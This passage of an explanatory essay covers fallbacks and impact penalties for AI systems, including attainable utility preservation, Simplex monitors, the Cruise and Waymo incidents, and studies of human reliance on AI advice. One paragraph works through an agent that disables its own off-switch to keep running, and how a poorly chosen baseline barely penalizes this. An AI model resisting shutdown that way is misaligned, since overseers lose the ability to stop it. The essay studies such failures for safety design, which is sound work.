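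The starting-state baseline handles the vase well, because the vase was intact at the start. It fails in another test, where the belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent takes the plate off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

The stepwise baseline avoids both errors, but only if the agent looks ahead. One step after the agent puts the vase back, the vase is still intact, so comparing outcomes then would show no harm. By the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The agent therefore has to compare two simulated futures, one in which it puts the vase back and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

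Some undoing is useful, though. Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023) gives the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it again. Under the stepwise baseline, closing the door counts as a new change. But Naiff and Goel also warn that reversing an old change can do serious harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on it.

In the dosing clinic, too, returning a patient to the old dose after six months on the AI's higher dose doesn't put them in the condition they would be in if they had never switched. The doctor therefore has to judge the fallback from the patient's present condition, as with the stepwise baseline.

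### Attainable utility preservation

The stepwise baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who use it in a method called *attainable utility preservation*. The idea is that an action with large effects usually makes many other goals easier or harder to reach. The method gives the agent a set of these other goals, called auxiliary goals, and penalizes any change in how well it could pursue them:

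penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* after taking the action, and the sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. The agent then maximizes an adjusted reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the reward for the task itself, and *λ* sets how cautious the agent is. Because the formula divides by the total value of doing nothing, the result doesn't depend on the units the designer uses to score the auxiliary goals.

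Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. It has two auxiliary goals, each worth 5 if it does nothing, and *λ* is 0.5. These numbers are invented:

| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary goals | Penalty | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 1 | 0 and 4 | 6 | 1 − 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.70 |
| Walk around it | 0.9 | 5 and 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2/10 = 0.89 |

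The robot walks around the vase, although nobody told it that vases matter. If *λ* were below about 0.17, it would take the shortcut.

The auxiliary goals don't need to be well chosen. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour. In five small, very simple grid worlds, the full method avoided the side effect every time. With the inaction baseline instead, the agent put a rescued vase back on its belt, and with the starting-state baseline it blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. The planning agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which no real system has.

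The formula penalizes gains as well as losses because an agent that escapes being switched off gains ability. Turner and colleagues' example also shows why "doing nothing" needs a specified duration. Suppose people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its one auxiliary goal earns a point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now makes that goal worth 250. Doing nothing for one step makes it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next, so the penalty is only 1. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch with doing nothing until the shutdown, the penalty is about 250.

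### The car in a bend

Krakovna and colleagues give the main counterexample to using inaction as the baseline for penalizing an agent's effects. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car isn't a loss compared with a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

Turner's formula does even worse here, because it also penalizes gains. Suppose the auxiliary goals are worth 10 in total if the car stays on the road, 9 if it stays on the road but the coffee spills, and 1 if it crashes. With *λ* at 0.5, driving carefully gets a penalty of 0.5 × 9/1 = 4.5 points, while driving carelessly gets 0.5 × 8/1 = 4, so spilling the coffee improves the score. Unless the reward for staying on the road is more than 4 points above the reward for crashing, the best choice is to let go of the wheel.

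Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task, such as surgery, that takes a sequence of actions and is harmful to interrupt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline for the car, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one that works for every task. Someone who understands driving has to supply the car's baseline.

A bad reference point can mislead people in the same way. If a clinic's screen compares a proposed drug with no treatment, almost any drug that works will look good, including one that is worse than the drug the patient already takes.

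### What "without the AI" means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a different reference point, the world in which nobody deploys the agent. Their *baseline value* is the total reward people can expect in that world, and an agent that achieves less is doing harm. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm in this sense, but that is hardly a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point. The *orthogonal value* is what people could expect if the state of the world had nothing to do with their preferences, as if all the benefits of past and future human effort had disappeared. With *V* for the agent's result, *B* for the baseline value and *O* for the orthogonal value, performance is catastrophic to degree *η* if

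*V* ≤ *B* − *η*(*B* − *O*)

where *η* runs from 0 to 1. In their example, the world is a position on a grid, with one spot that people like and another that they dislike. People have already moved close to the good spot and, without an agent, tend to keep moving closer. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half.

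Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the further progress they would make. A designer who assumes that nothing would change without the agent counts only the 4.1. An agent that achieves 5 then looks like an improvement, although people would have reached 7.8 without it.

Marklund and colleagues describe two related reference points. Research on side effects typically compares an agent with one that takes no action, but does so to measure the agent's impact rather than how good its results are. Kosoy, whose agent asks a mentor for help, proposed in a 2021 blog post using an agent that always delegates to the human as the reference point. Marklund and colleagues call this closely related to their baseline but don't compare the two numerically.

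Taking no action, handing control to the person, and never having installed the agent can lead to very different outcomes. In a moving car, an agent that takes no action crashes, while one that always delegates leaves the driving to the person. If nobody had installed the agent, the person might have taken the train. Comparing the agent with that alternative is right when deciding whether to install it, but doesn't help someone already on the motorway, whose fallback is to take the wheel if they can do so in time.

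### Simplex: switching while the fallback still works

Control engineers have a standard way to deal with the time limit. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the *Simplex* design, which has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which engineers can't fully verify
- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have proved safe under stated conditions
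- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before something goes wrong, because afterwards the simple controller may be unable to help. Engineers therefore work out the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits. This region leaves out some states that are still within those limits. At each check, the monitor switches to the simple controller if the complex one could take the system outside the recovery region before the next check.

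Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle, and the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the complex controller might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in between, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller about 43 metres from the obstacle. If it switches only at 30 metres, when nothing has gone wrong yet, the car hits the obstacle at 36 km/h.

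The recovery region also changes with conditions. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 80 metres to stop. A monitor that still switches at 43 metres would hand over to a controller proven safe only for dry roads, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 49 km/h.

A person can act as the simple controller, but the recovery region is then smaller. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and take over, the car travels another 100 metres in that time, so handing over to the driver is safe only from at least 140 metres away on a dry road. Between 43 and 140 metres, the car can still brake in time by itself, but the driver would take over too late.

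Simplex is attractive for AI because the complex controller can be anything, including a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the monitor. But the monitor must correctly identify the system's state, which in a city can be as difficult as driving.

### Cruise: the wrong stopping routine

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the driverless car braked hard and swerved right but still struck her. It stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over out of traffic. It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres) and left her trapped and seriously injured, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Recalls, Updates Its Self-Driving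 Cars After Accident*.

Cruise had built two fallbacks into its software for use after a collision. The car would either pull over or stay where it was, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard. But the software wrongly classed this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over with a person on the ground in front of the car.

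The car in the bend crashes because it does nothing, but doing nothing was the right response here. No general preference for stopping or moving would get both cases right. The failure was in identifying the state, which the monitor does in a Simplex design.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The company reported that with the update, the car would have remained stationary. Its review of driving data and simulations took about three weeks, partly because such situations are rare. Their rarity also makes fallbacks hard to test, since a routine may have succeeded thousands of times without being tried in the situation that matters.

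### Waymo: many fallbacks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They also sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo set up these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its statement after the power cut. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

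This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but requests spiked and a backlog built up. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

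Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and employees or others had to retrieve it after the rest. The count includes cars held up by ordinary traffic, so not all the stops were at dark traffic lights. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, seems to be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

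Where the cars stopped matters more than how many times they stopped. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

Waiting for a human to confirm is a sensible fallback for a single car. It failed because one event triggered it in many cars that all depended on the same group of people, about 70 remote assistants according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo hasn't disclosed how many requests they received, but a hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. If all 70 are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. At 120 requests a minute, hardly any cars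 have to wait. At 160, a third more, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting and a car joining the queue waits over two minutes, long enough to block a junction.

Waiting cars also make the fallback worse for each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free one car before another could move. This is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. In Simplex terms, whether a car can safely stop and ask depends on how many others are doing the same, which the car's own sensors can't measure.

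Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but cars will more often proceed without help at junctions where they would previously have requested it. Whether that is safer overall depends on how often remote assistants prevented mistakes, and Waymo hasn't published that figure.

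### What to ask before calling a fallback known-safe

A designer should call a fallback known-safe only if they can say which states it works from, how long it works, how many users can rely on it at once, and what evidence supports these claims.

A plan that specifies which fallback is safe in each state also has to specify how the system will recognize that state. Cruise's system had the right fallback available but used the other one. In the clinic, the current rule may have a long record with patients who have always followed it, but patients on the AI's higher dose may need to come down gradually. If so, their known-safe fallback is a schedule for reducing the dose, which someone has to write before the first patient needs it.

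A fallback's time limit is easy to overlook because a stopped system looks stable. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Keeping a patient on the present dose until a specialist replies may be fine overnight but not for a month. If a fallback is safe only for a limited time, the screen that shows it should also show when that time ends.

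Designers should also test a fallback with everyone using it at once. If a hospital's AI system goes down, every ward may phone the same pharmacist. One remedy is a second fallback that needs no shared resource. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, which gets them out of the way without needing a remote assistant to answer at every junction. A car that has waited too long for an answer could do this automatically if it can find a safe place to park.

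A fallback that works in all of 300 independent trials probably fails less than 1% of the time, at 95% confidence. But 800 cars in one power cut are closer to one independent trial than to 800, because a problem that affects one car is likely to affect many. The trials also have to cover the conditions in which people will need the fallback. Eleven months after the power cut, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company could have learned very little about floods from good results at dark traffic lights.

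## Do people decide better when alternatives are shown beside a recommendation?

Suppose the dosing clinic has checked that its current rule is a known-safe fallback and now prints the rule's dose beside the AI's. Doctors who used to accept every AI dose now accept it for 90% of familiar patients and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Treatment then works for 84.25% of patients, up from 82.5%. If the doctors instead accept only half the AI's doses in each group, the rate drops to 81.25%. In experiments, people who see alternatives tend to respond somewhere between these two patterns, and their overall accuracy rarely changes much.

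### How selective people have to be

How much more selective people have to become depends on the AI. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the AI's proposal is better than the fallback, *G* the average gain from accepting it in those cases, and *L* the average loss from accepting it in the others. If acceptance falls for both kinds of proposal, people do better overall when

(fall for good proposals) / (fall for bad proposals) < (1 − *s*)*L* / (*sG*)

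In the clinic, *s* is 0.75, *G* is 10 percentage points and *L* is 20, so the limit is again two thirds. The choosier doctors have a ratio of 0.2, and those who doubt everything have a ratio of 1.

The limit gets stricter as the AI improves. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a right answer always means giving a wrong one, so *G* and *L* are equal. The limit is then one third if the AI is right 75% of the time, and one nineteenth if it is right 95% of the time. At 95%, rejecting even a small share of the AI's right answers can outweigh the benefit of rejecting its wrong ones.

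### One recommended treatment or several options

Doctors treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that finds the 100 most similar cases in past hospital records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. They first estimated how well its recommendations would have worked for 6,928 patients, and overall the recommendations looked better than what the patients' doctors had done. But this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as those where the plausible treatments differed widely, and complex cases are where doctors most want help.

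The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians between four and six complex cases each, from a set of six. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments. They had no AI help on one case, picked at random. On the others, they saw one of three displays, depending on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned them:

- one recommended treatment
- two or three options to consider, the treatments with the lowest estimated risk of death
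- one to three options to avoid, the treatments with the highest estimated risk.

Five experienced specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice. A choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case. The last column of this table estimates what would have happened if the physicians had always followed the advice:

| Display | Optimal choices | If always followed |
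|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the displays led to significantly different results from having no AI. Showing a single recommendation was significantly better only than showing options to avoid. In a supplementary analysis that also counted "good enough" treatments and adjusted for the quality of the advice, the single recommendation did better than both unaided decisions and showing options to consider.

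Physicians given options to consider always saw the recommended treatment plus one or two others, yet they made fewer optimal choices than physicians given only the recommendation. The difference in the main analysis could be due to chance, but that analysis gives no sign that the extra options helped.

### How physicians improved on poor advice

Physicians shown a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it (56.3% against 31.8%). The AI still influenced them. They chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

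The difference came from how often physicians chose a nearby plan, one that matched the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. The share choosing a nearby plan fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. With poor advice, nearby plans were much more likely to be optimal than distant ones. In one case, a woman had a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. The AI could recommend only fixed combinations, but physicians who saw its recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to choose to start a vasopressor only if fluids failed.

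Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation*. They think that disagreeing with a recommendation led physicians to reassess the patient and then move partway towards the AI's plan. The rise from 25.5% to 38.8% is not statistically significant on its own, although the shifts for good and poor advice differ significantly from each other. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain their main result, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. If the finding holds up, the clinic's formula is incomplete, because it only covers doctors who accept the AI's dose or fall back on the rule. A doctor who chooses a dose between the two might do better or worse than either.

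The options to consider had a different effect, raising the share of choices that went to a listed treatment from 15.6% without AI to 38.5%. The increase didn't differ significantly between good and poor lists. Physicians chose the treatments on poor lists only 1.8% of the time without AI, but 17.8% of the time when the AI listed them. The list of options to avoid could also mislead physicians. When it wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

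Some physicians also found it confusing to see several options. Six made comments like this one: "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Five of the six were in the group given options to consider. The researchers suggest that these physicians put their effort into working out why the AI's options diverged, which left less for the patient. Physicians given a single recommendation were more likely to report that the AI made them second-guess their own plan. These findings are self-reported, and the written comments come from only a few physicians.

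None of these displays presented an option as the physician's fallback. The AI's second and third choices came from the same 100 past cases as its first, so if those cases were a bad guide to the patient, the whole list was likely to be poor. A clinic's dosing rule has a different source, so it can be right when the AI is wrong.

### Second opinions

Another person's answer is closer to a fallback, because that person can make different mistakes from the AI. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people recruited online to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI system answered for every review and was right on 15. Some participants also saw the answer of a peer who had judged the reviews without AI. The researchers chose some peers who often agreed with the AI, some who agreed about half the time and some who rarely did.

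In the first experiment, with 428 participants, second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. With the peers who agreed most, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. The rise was about half the size of the fall, which is above the limit of a third for this task, so accuracy should fall by roughly 1.6 points. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. In the dosing clinic, where the limit is two thirds, the same reaction would raise the success rate, but only by about 0.1 points.

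A second experiment, with 516 participants, varied the stated source of the second opinion. The second opinion had much the same effects whether participants thought it came from a person or another AI system. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them.

In the first experiment, participants became less likely to follow the AI when the peer disagreed with it, regardless of which was right, but no more likely to follow it when the peer agreed. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have used disagreement as a rough sign of how good the AI was in general, without working out who was right about each review.

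The peers were also often wrong. The agreement rates in the paper imply that peers who agreed most with the AI were right about 72% of the time, the middle group 52%, and those who agreed least 42%, which is worse than chance. Participants saw a peer's answer but not that peer's record, so they had little basis for judging how much weight the answer deserved. A clinic that prints "should work in about 80 of 100 patients" beside the current rule's dose gives doctors the information these participants lacked.

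In a third experiment, with 336 participants, people saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. Just over a third of those who had the button ever used it. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose and over-reliance didn't fall significantly.

The result was better for 31 people who used the button at least once and whose peers mostly agreed with the AI. The researchers matched them with similar people who had no button. Over-reliance was 47% among the button users and 61% among their matches, without a significant increase in under-reliance. Accuracy was 73% for the button users and 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. Under-reliance did rise among the 44 button users whose peers mostly disagreed with the AI.

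This is weak evidence for showing alternatives only on request. The matched comparison was exploratory, and people who ask for a second opinion may differ from others in ways that matching on age, education and similar traits can't account for. Their requests also depended little on whether the AI was right. In the group with mostly agreeing peers, people who asked at least once did so on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

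### Evidence for each option

An AI system can also give arguments for and against several options without recommending any of them. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI that helped 140 people sort short news items into business, entertainment and politics. Participants first answered on their own, then saw the AI's help and could change their answer.

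| Role | What the AI showed |
|---|---|
| Recommender | Its own answer, with the words for and against it |
| Analyser | The words for and against every category, with two likely categories marked |
| Devil's advocate | Only the words against the participant's first answer, with another category to consider |

In a pilot study, people working alone got about 80% of the items right. The researchers told participants whether the AI was stronger than that, at 90%, or weaker, at 65%. With the stronger AI, people were most accurate when it simply recommended an answer. With the weaker one, they tended to be most accurate with the analyser, but only its lead over the devil's advocate was significant.

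This fits the selectivity limit, since doubting the AI does more harm when it is usually right. With the weaker AI, both the analyser and the devil's advocate led to less over-reliance than the recommender. But the devil's advocate objected to every first answer, even when the AI agreed with it. Constant objections are a poor guide to which answers need changing, which may be why this role performed worse. Each combination of role and accuracy had only a little over 20 participants, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

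The analyser replaces the recommendation, so this experiment doesn't test showing alternatives beside one. Benk and Miller tested both arrangements in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026). They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some chosen to mislead. One group had no AI. Three groups got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time: one got it alone, one with an explanation, and one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group got evidence to explore but no recommendation, which the researchers call *hypothesis-driven* support.

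Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the recommendations changed how much evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts a share into its position on a standard normal curve, then

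*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means the person says yes on weaker evidence. Suppose one person accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones, while another accepts 84% of real themes and 50% of false ones. If half the themes are real, both people are right 67% of the time, and both have a *d′* of 1. But *c* is 0.5 for the first person and −0.5 for the second, because the first person's errors are mostly rejections of real themes, while the second's are mostly acceptances of false ones.

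Compared with having no AI, *c* was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, by 0.34 with an explanation added, and by 0.21 with the tool for exploring other interpretations. Letting people explore alternatives therefore did not remove the recommendation's influence on their standard of evidence. Hypothesis-driven support, which leaves out the recommendation, mostly avoided this effect: *c* was lower by only 0.09, which is not significant. However, people took 48.5 seconds per decision with this support, against 28.9 with a recommendation alone.

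Benk and Miller describe the shift as a hidden bias. Whether it does harm depends on which error is worse. People without AI were strict in this task, so lowering their threshold may partly have corrected a tendency to miss real themes. A lower threshold should worry an investigator naming suspects, but a doctor screening for a treatable disease might welcome it. Researchers can see the effect only if they count the two kinds of error separately, as with the clinicians who missed treatments after an AI deferred to them.

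### Thermostats and flight routes

Seeing several options can make people more critical of all of them. Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006), in *Getting the right design and the design right*, had 48 students and recent graduates try out paper mock-ups of a home thermostat. Each of the three designs had 12 people who saw only that design, and another 12 people saw all three. Everyone rated what they saw on a ten-point scale:

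| Design | Seen alone | Seen with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Round dials | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Sliders | 7.9 | 6.9 |

The fall in ratings for the drop-down lists was not quite significant. People who saw a single design were also more reluctant to criticize it. Tohidi and colleagues had expected this, partly because seeing several designs suggests that nobody has settled on one yet. A lone dose on a clinic's screen might look like a decision someone has already made. But none of the thermostat designs was the right answer, and ratings fell for all three. The result shows that people judged more harshly overall, while doctors at the clinic need to be harsher specifically about the doses that are wrong.

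In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around storms, a task with better and worse answers. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met their limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and saw a computer suggestion as soon as the problem appeared.

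In one case, the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose that route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who got one automatically. The pattern fits over-reliance on the computer, but with groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be chance.

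The pilots who got the automatic suggestion did examine alternatives. Nine of them worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could ask. Several found the better western route but ruled it out because it had moderate turbulence near the end. They then accepted the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was for the storms beside it. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

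These pilots saw an alternative but judged it on a single flaw instead of comparing the two routes as a whole. A display could make this less likely by giving the same facts about every option, such as the risk of meeting a storm on each route. In the clinic, it would show the success rate and main risk of both the current rule's dose and the AI's dose.

The computer's suggestions helped when they were good. In another case, four of the ten pilots who sketched routes without suggestions went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in this group hadn't checked the wind. Of the 20 pilots who had the computer's suggestions, 19 went north.

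The automatic message also named the original route and told pilots they could accept it, accept the computer's route or develop their own. The original route was an apparent fallback, but it ran into the storm, and pilots in all three groups could see that route. Layton and colleagues therefore can't show what difference it makes to display a fallback that works.

### The missing experiment

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) came closer by making the current plan an explicit option, though without AI. In the study, 402 US physicians each considered two invented patients with chronic pain. For each patient, they could keep the current plan or switch to an alternative with a different painkiller. Physicians who saw one alternative switched in 44% of decisions, and those who saw two or more switched in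 62%. Three or four alternatives had no more effect than two. Redelmeier and Shafir's 1995 experiment found the opposite, with 47% switching when offered one alternative and 28% when offered two.

Every physician in the 2025 trial saw the current plan, so the trial can't show what would happen without it. The researchers also deliberately made all the options reasonable, so switching was neither right nor wrong. Still, the result suggests that an AI system that lists three versions of its own proposal beside a single fallback may draw people away from the fallback even if none of the three is better.

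None of these experiments compares people who see only an AI's proposal with people who see the same proposal beside a labelled alternative of current practice or no action. They therefore don't directly test the central claim that people decide better when they can see their fallback.

A direct test could use simulated patients for whom the researchers know how well both the AI's dose and the current rule should work. They would randomly assign doctors to four groups working at the same time:

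| Group | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | No AI advice |
| 2 | The AI's dose |
| 3 | The AI's dose and its second choice |
| 4 | The AI's dose and the current rule's dose, each with its expected result |

Doctors in every group could look up the current rule, as they could in a real clinic. Comparing groups 2 and 4 would answer the main question. Group 3 would show whether any second option has the same effect, and group 1 would show whether the AI helps at all. Because group 4 also sees expected results, the researchers would need to print them for the AI's doses in groups 2 and 3 as well. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the fallback or the extra numbers caused any difference.

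The cases would have to give doctors a way to tell when to accept the AI's dose and when to reject it. If the printed success rates were always enough to identify the best dose, the experiment would only test whether doctors can read them. Some patients' notes should contain a fact that the software doesn't use, such as a medicine started yesterday, that makes the AI's dose a bad choice despite its good score. Other notes should contain unusual but harmless facts, so that doctors can't succeed just by rejecting the AI's dose whenever something looks unusual.

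The researchers should record how often doctors accept good and bad AI doses and score each choice by its expected result. Scoring choices by whether each patient recovers would add a lot of noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recoveries from 82.5% to 84.25%, they would need about 7,100 decisions per group. To detect a drop from 80% to 65% in the acceptance of bad doses, they would need only about 135 decisions on bad doses per group. Both figures would be higher in practice because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. The researchers would also need enough decisions on good doses to check that doctors hadn't become too much less likely to accept them.

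Researchers could show some of the doctors in group 4 an inflated figure for the fallback, such as 95 of 100 instead of 80, to measure how many good AI doses they then reject.

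## Should people make their own plan before they see the AI's?

A screen can show the dosing clinic's current rule because someone has written the rule down. A doctor's own plan may not exist yet, and a doctor who sees the AI's proposal first may never form one. Designers have tried three ways around this:

- *Deciding first.* The doctor chooses a dose, then sees the AI's dose and can switch to it.
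- *Critique.* The doctor enters a dose, and the system comments on its weaknesses.
- *Support without a recommendation.* The system supplies facts or evidence while the doctor works out a dose, but never proposes one.

In experiments, deciding first has sometimes helped people resist wrong advice, but it has hardly changed their overall accuracy. The other two arrangements look promising, but the studies are small and provide only limited evidence.

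### Deciding first

Doctors already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such devices *cognitive forcing* and tests whether they work with AI advice. In the experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

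In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In the three forcing designs, people either answered first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. These are the results for choosing the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
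| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the damage from wrong advice. But judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The one-point difference in overall accuracy is not significant.

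The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other either, so having one's own plan may matter less than slowing down.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses a design by asking users which they prefer could easily pick the one that leads them to accept more bad advice.

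The benefit also depended on a person's *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among those who scored low, the share went from 3% to 6%, which is not a significant change.

### When the AI argues against the person's plan

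Once someone has given an answer, an AI system can tailor its explanation to that answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. The AI suggested Pilates for one character, Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

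An ordinary explanation listed the reasons why Pilates suits Natalie. A *contrastive explanation* gave reasons to choose Pilates over a particular alternative, for example that it does more for flexibility, even though resistance training may build more muscle. For some participants, the alternative was the exercise that a model predicted many people would choose. Others chose an exercise first, and the explanation then compared Pilates with their choice. Afterwards, everyone took a test without AI.

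| | Correct during the task | Followed wrong AI advice | Correct in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 30% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with the predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Decided first, comparison with own choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

This time, deciding first did not reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanations were persuasive enough to cancel the benefit, because they told people exactly why their own choice was worse. That is plausible, but no group decided first and then saw an ordinary explanation, so the persuasive explanation may not be the cause. The possibility is still a good reason for caution. If a doctor enters the dose they have in mind, the software can use it to point out a real mistake, but also to make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

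The comparison with a predicted choice is close to showing a fallback. The researchers note that in medicine the alternative could be the treatment that guidelines recommend, and they cite earlier work in which clinicians said they wanted AI suggestions compared with existing standards of care. In this experiment, however, whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted choice shown was also wrong, and worse than the AI's. People had no good fallback then, so we can't tell from this result whether one would have helped.

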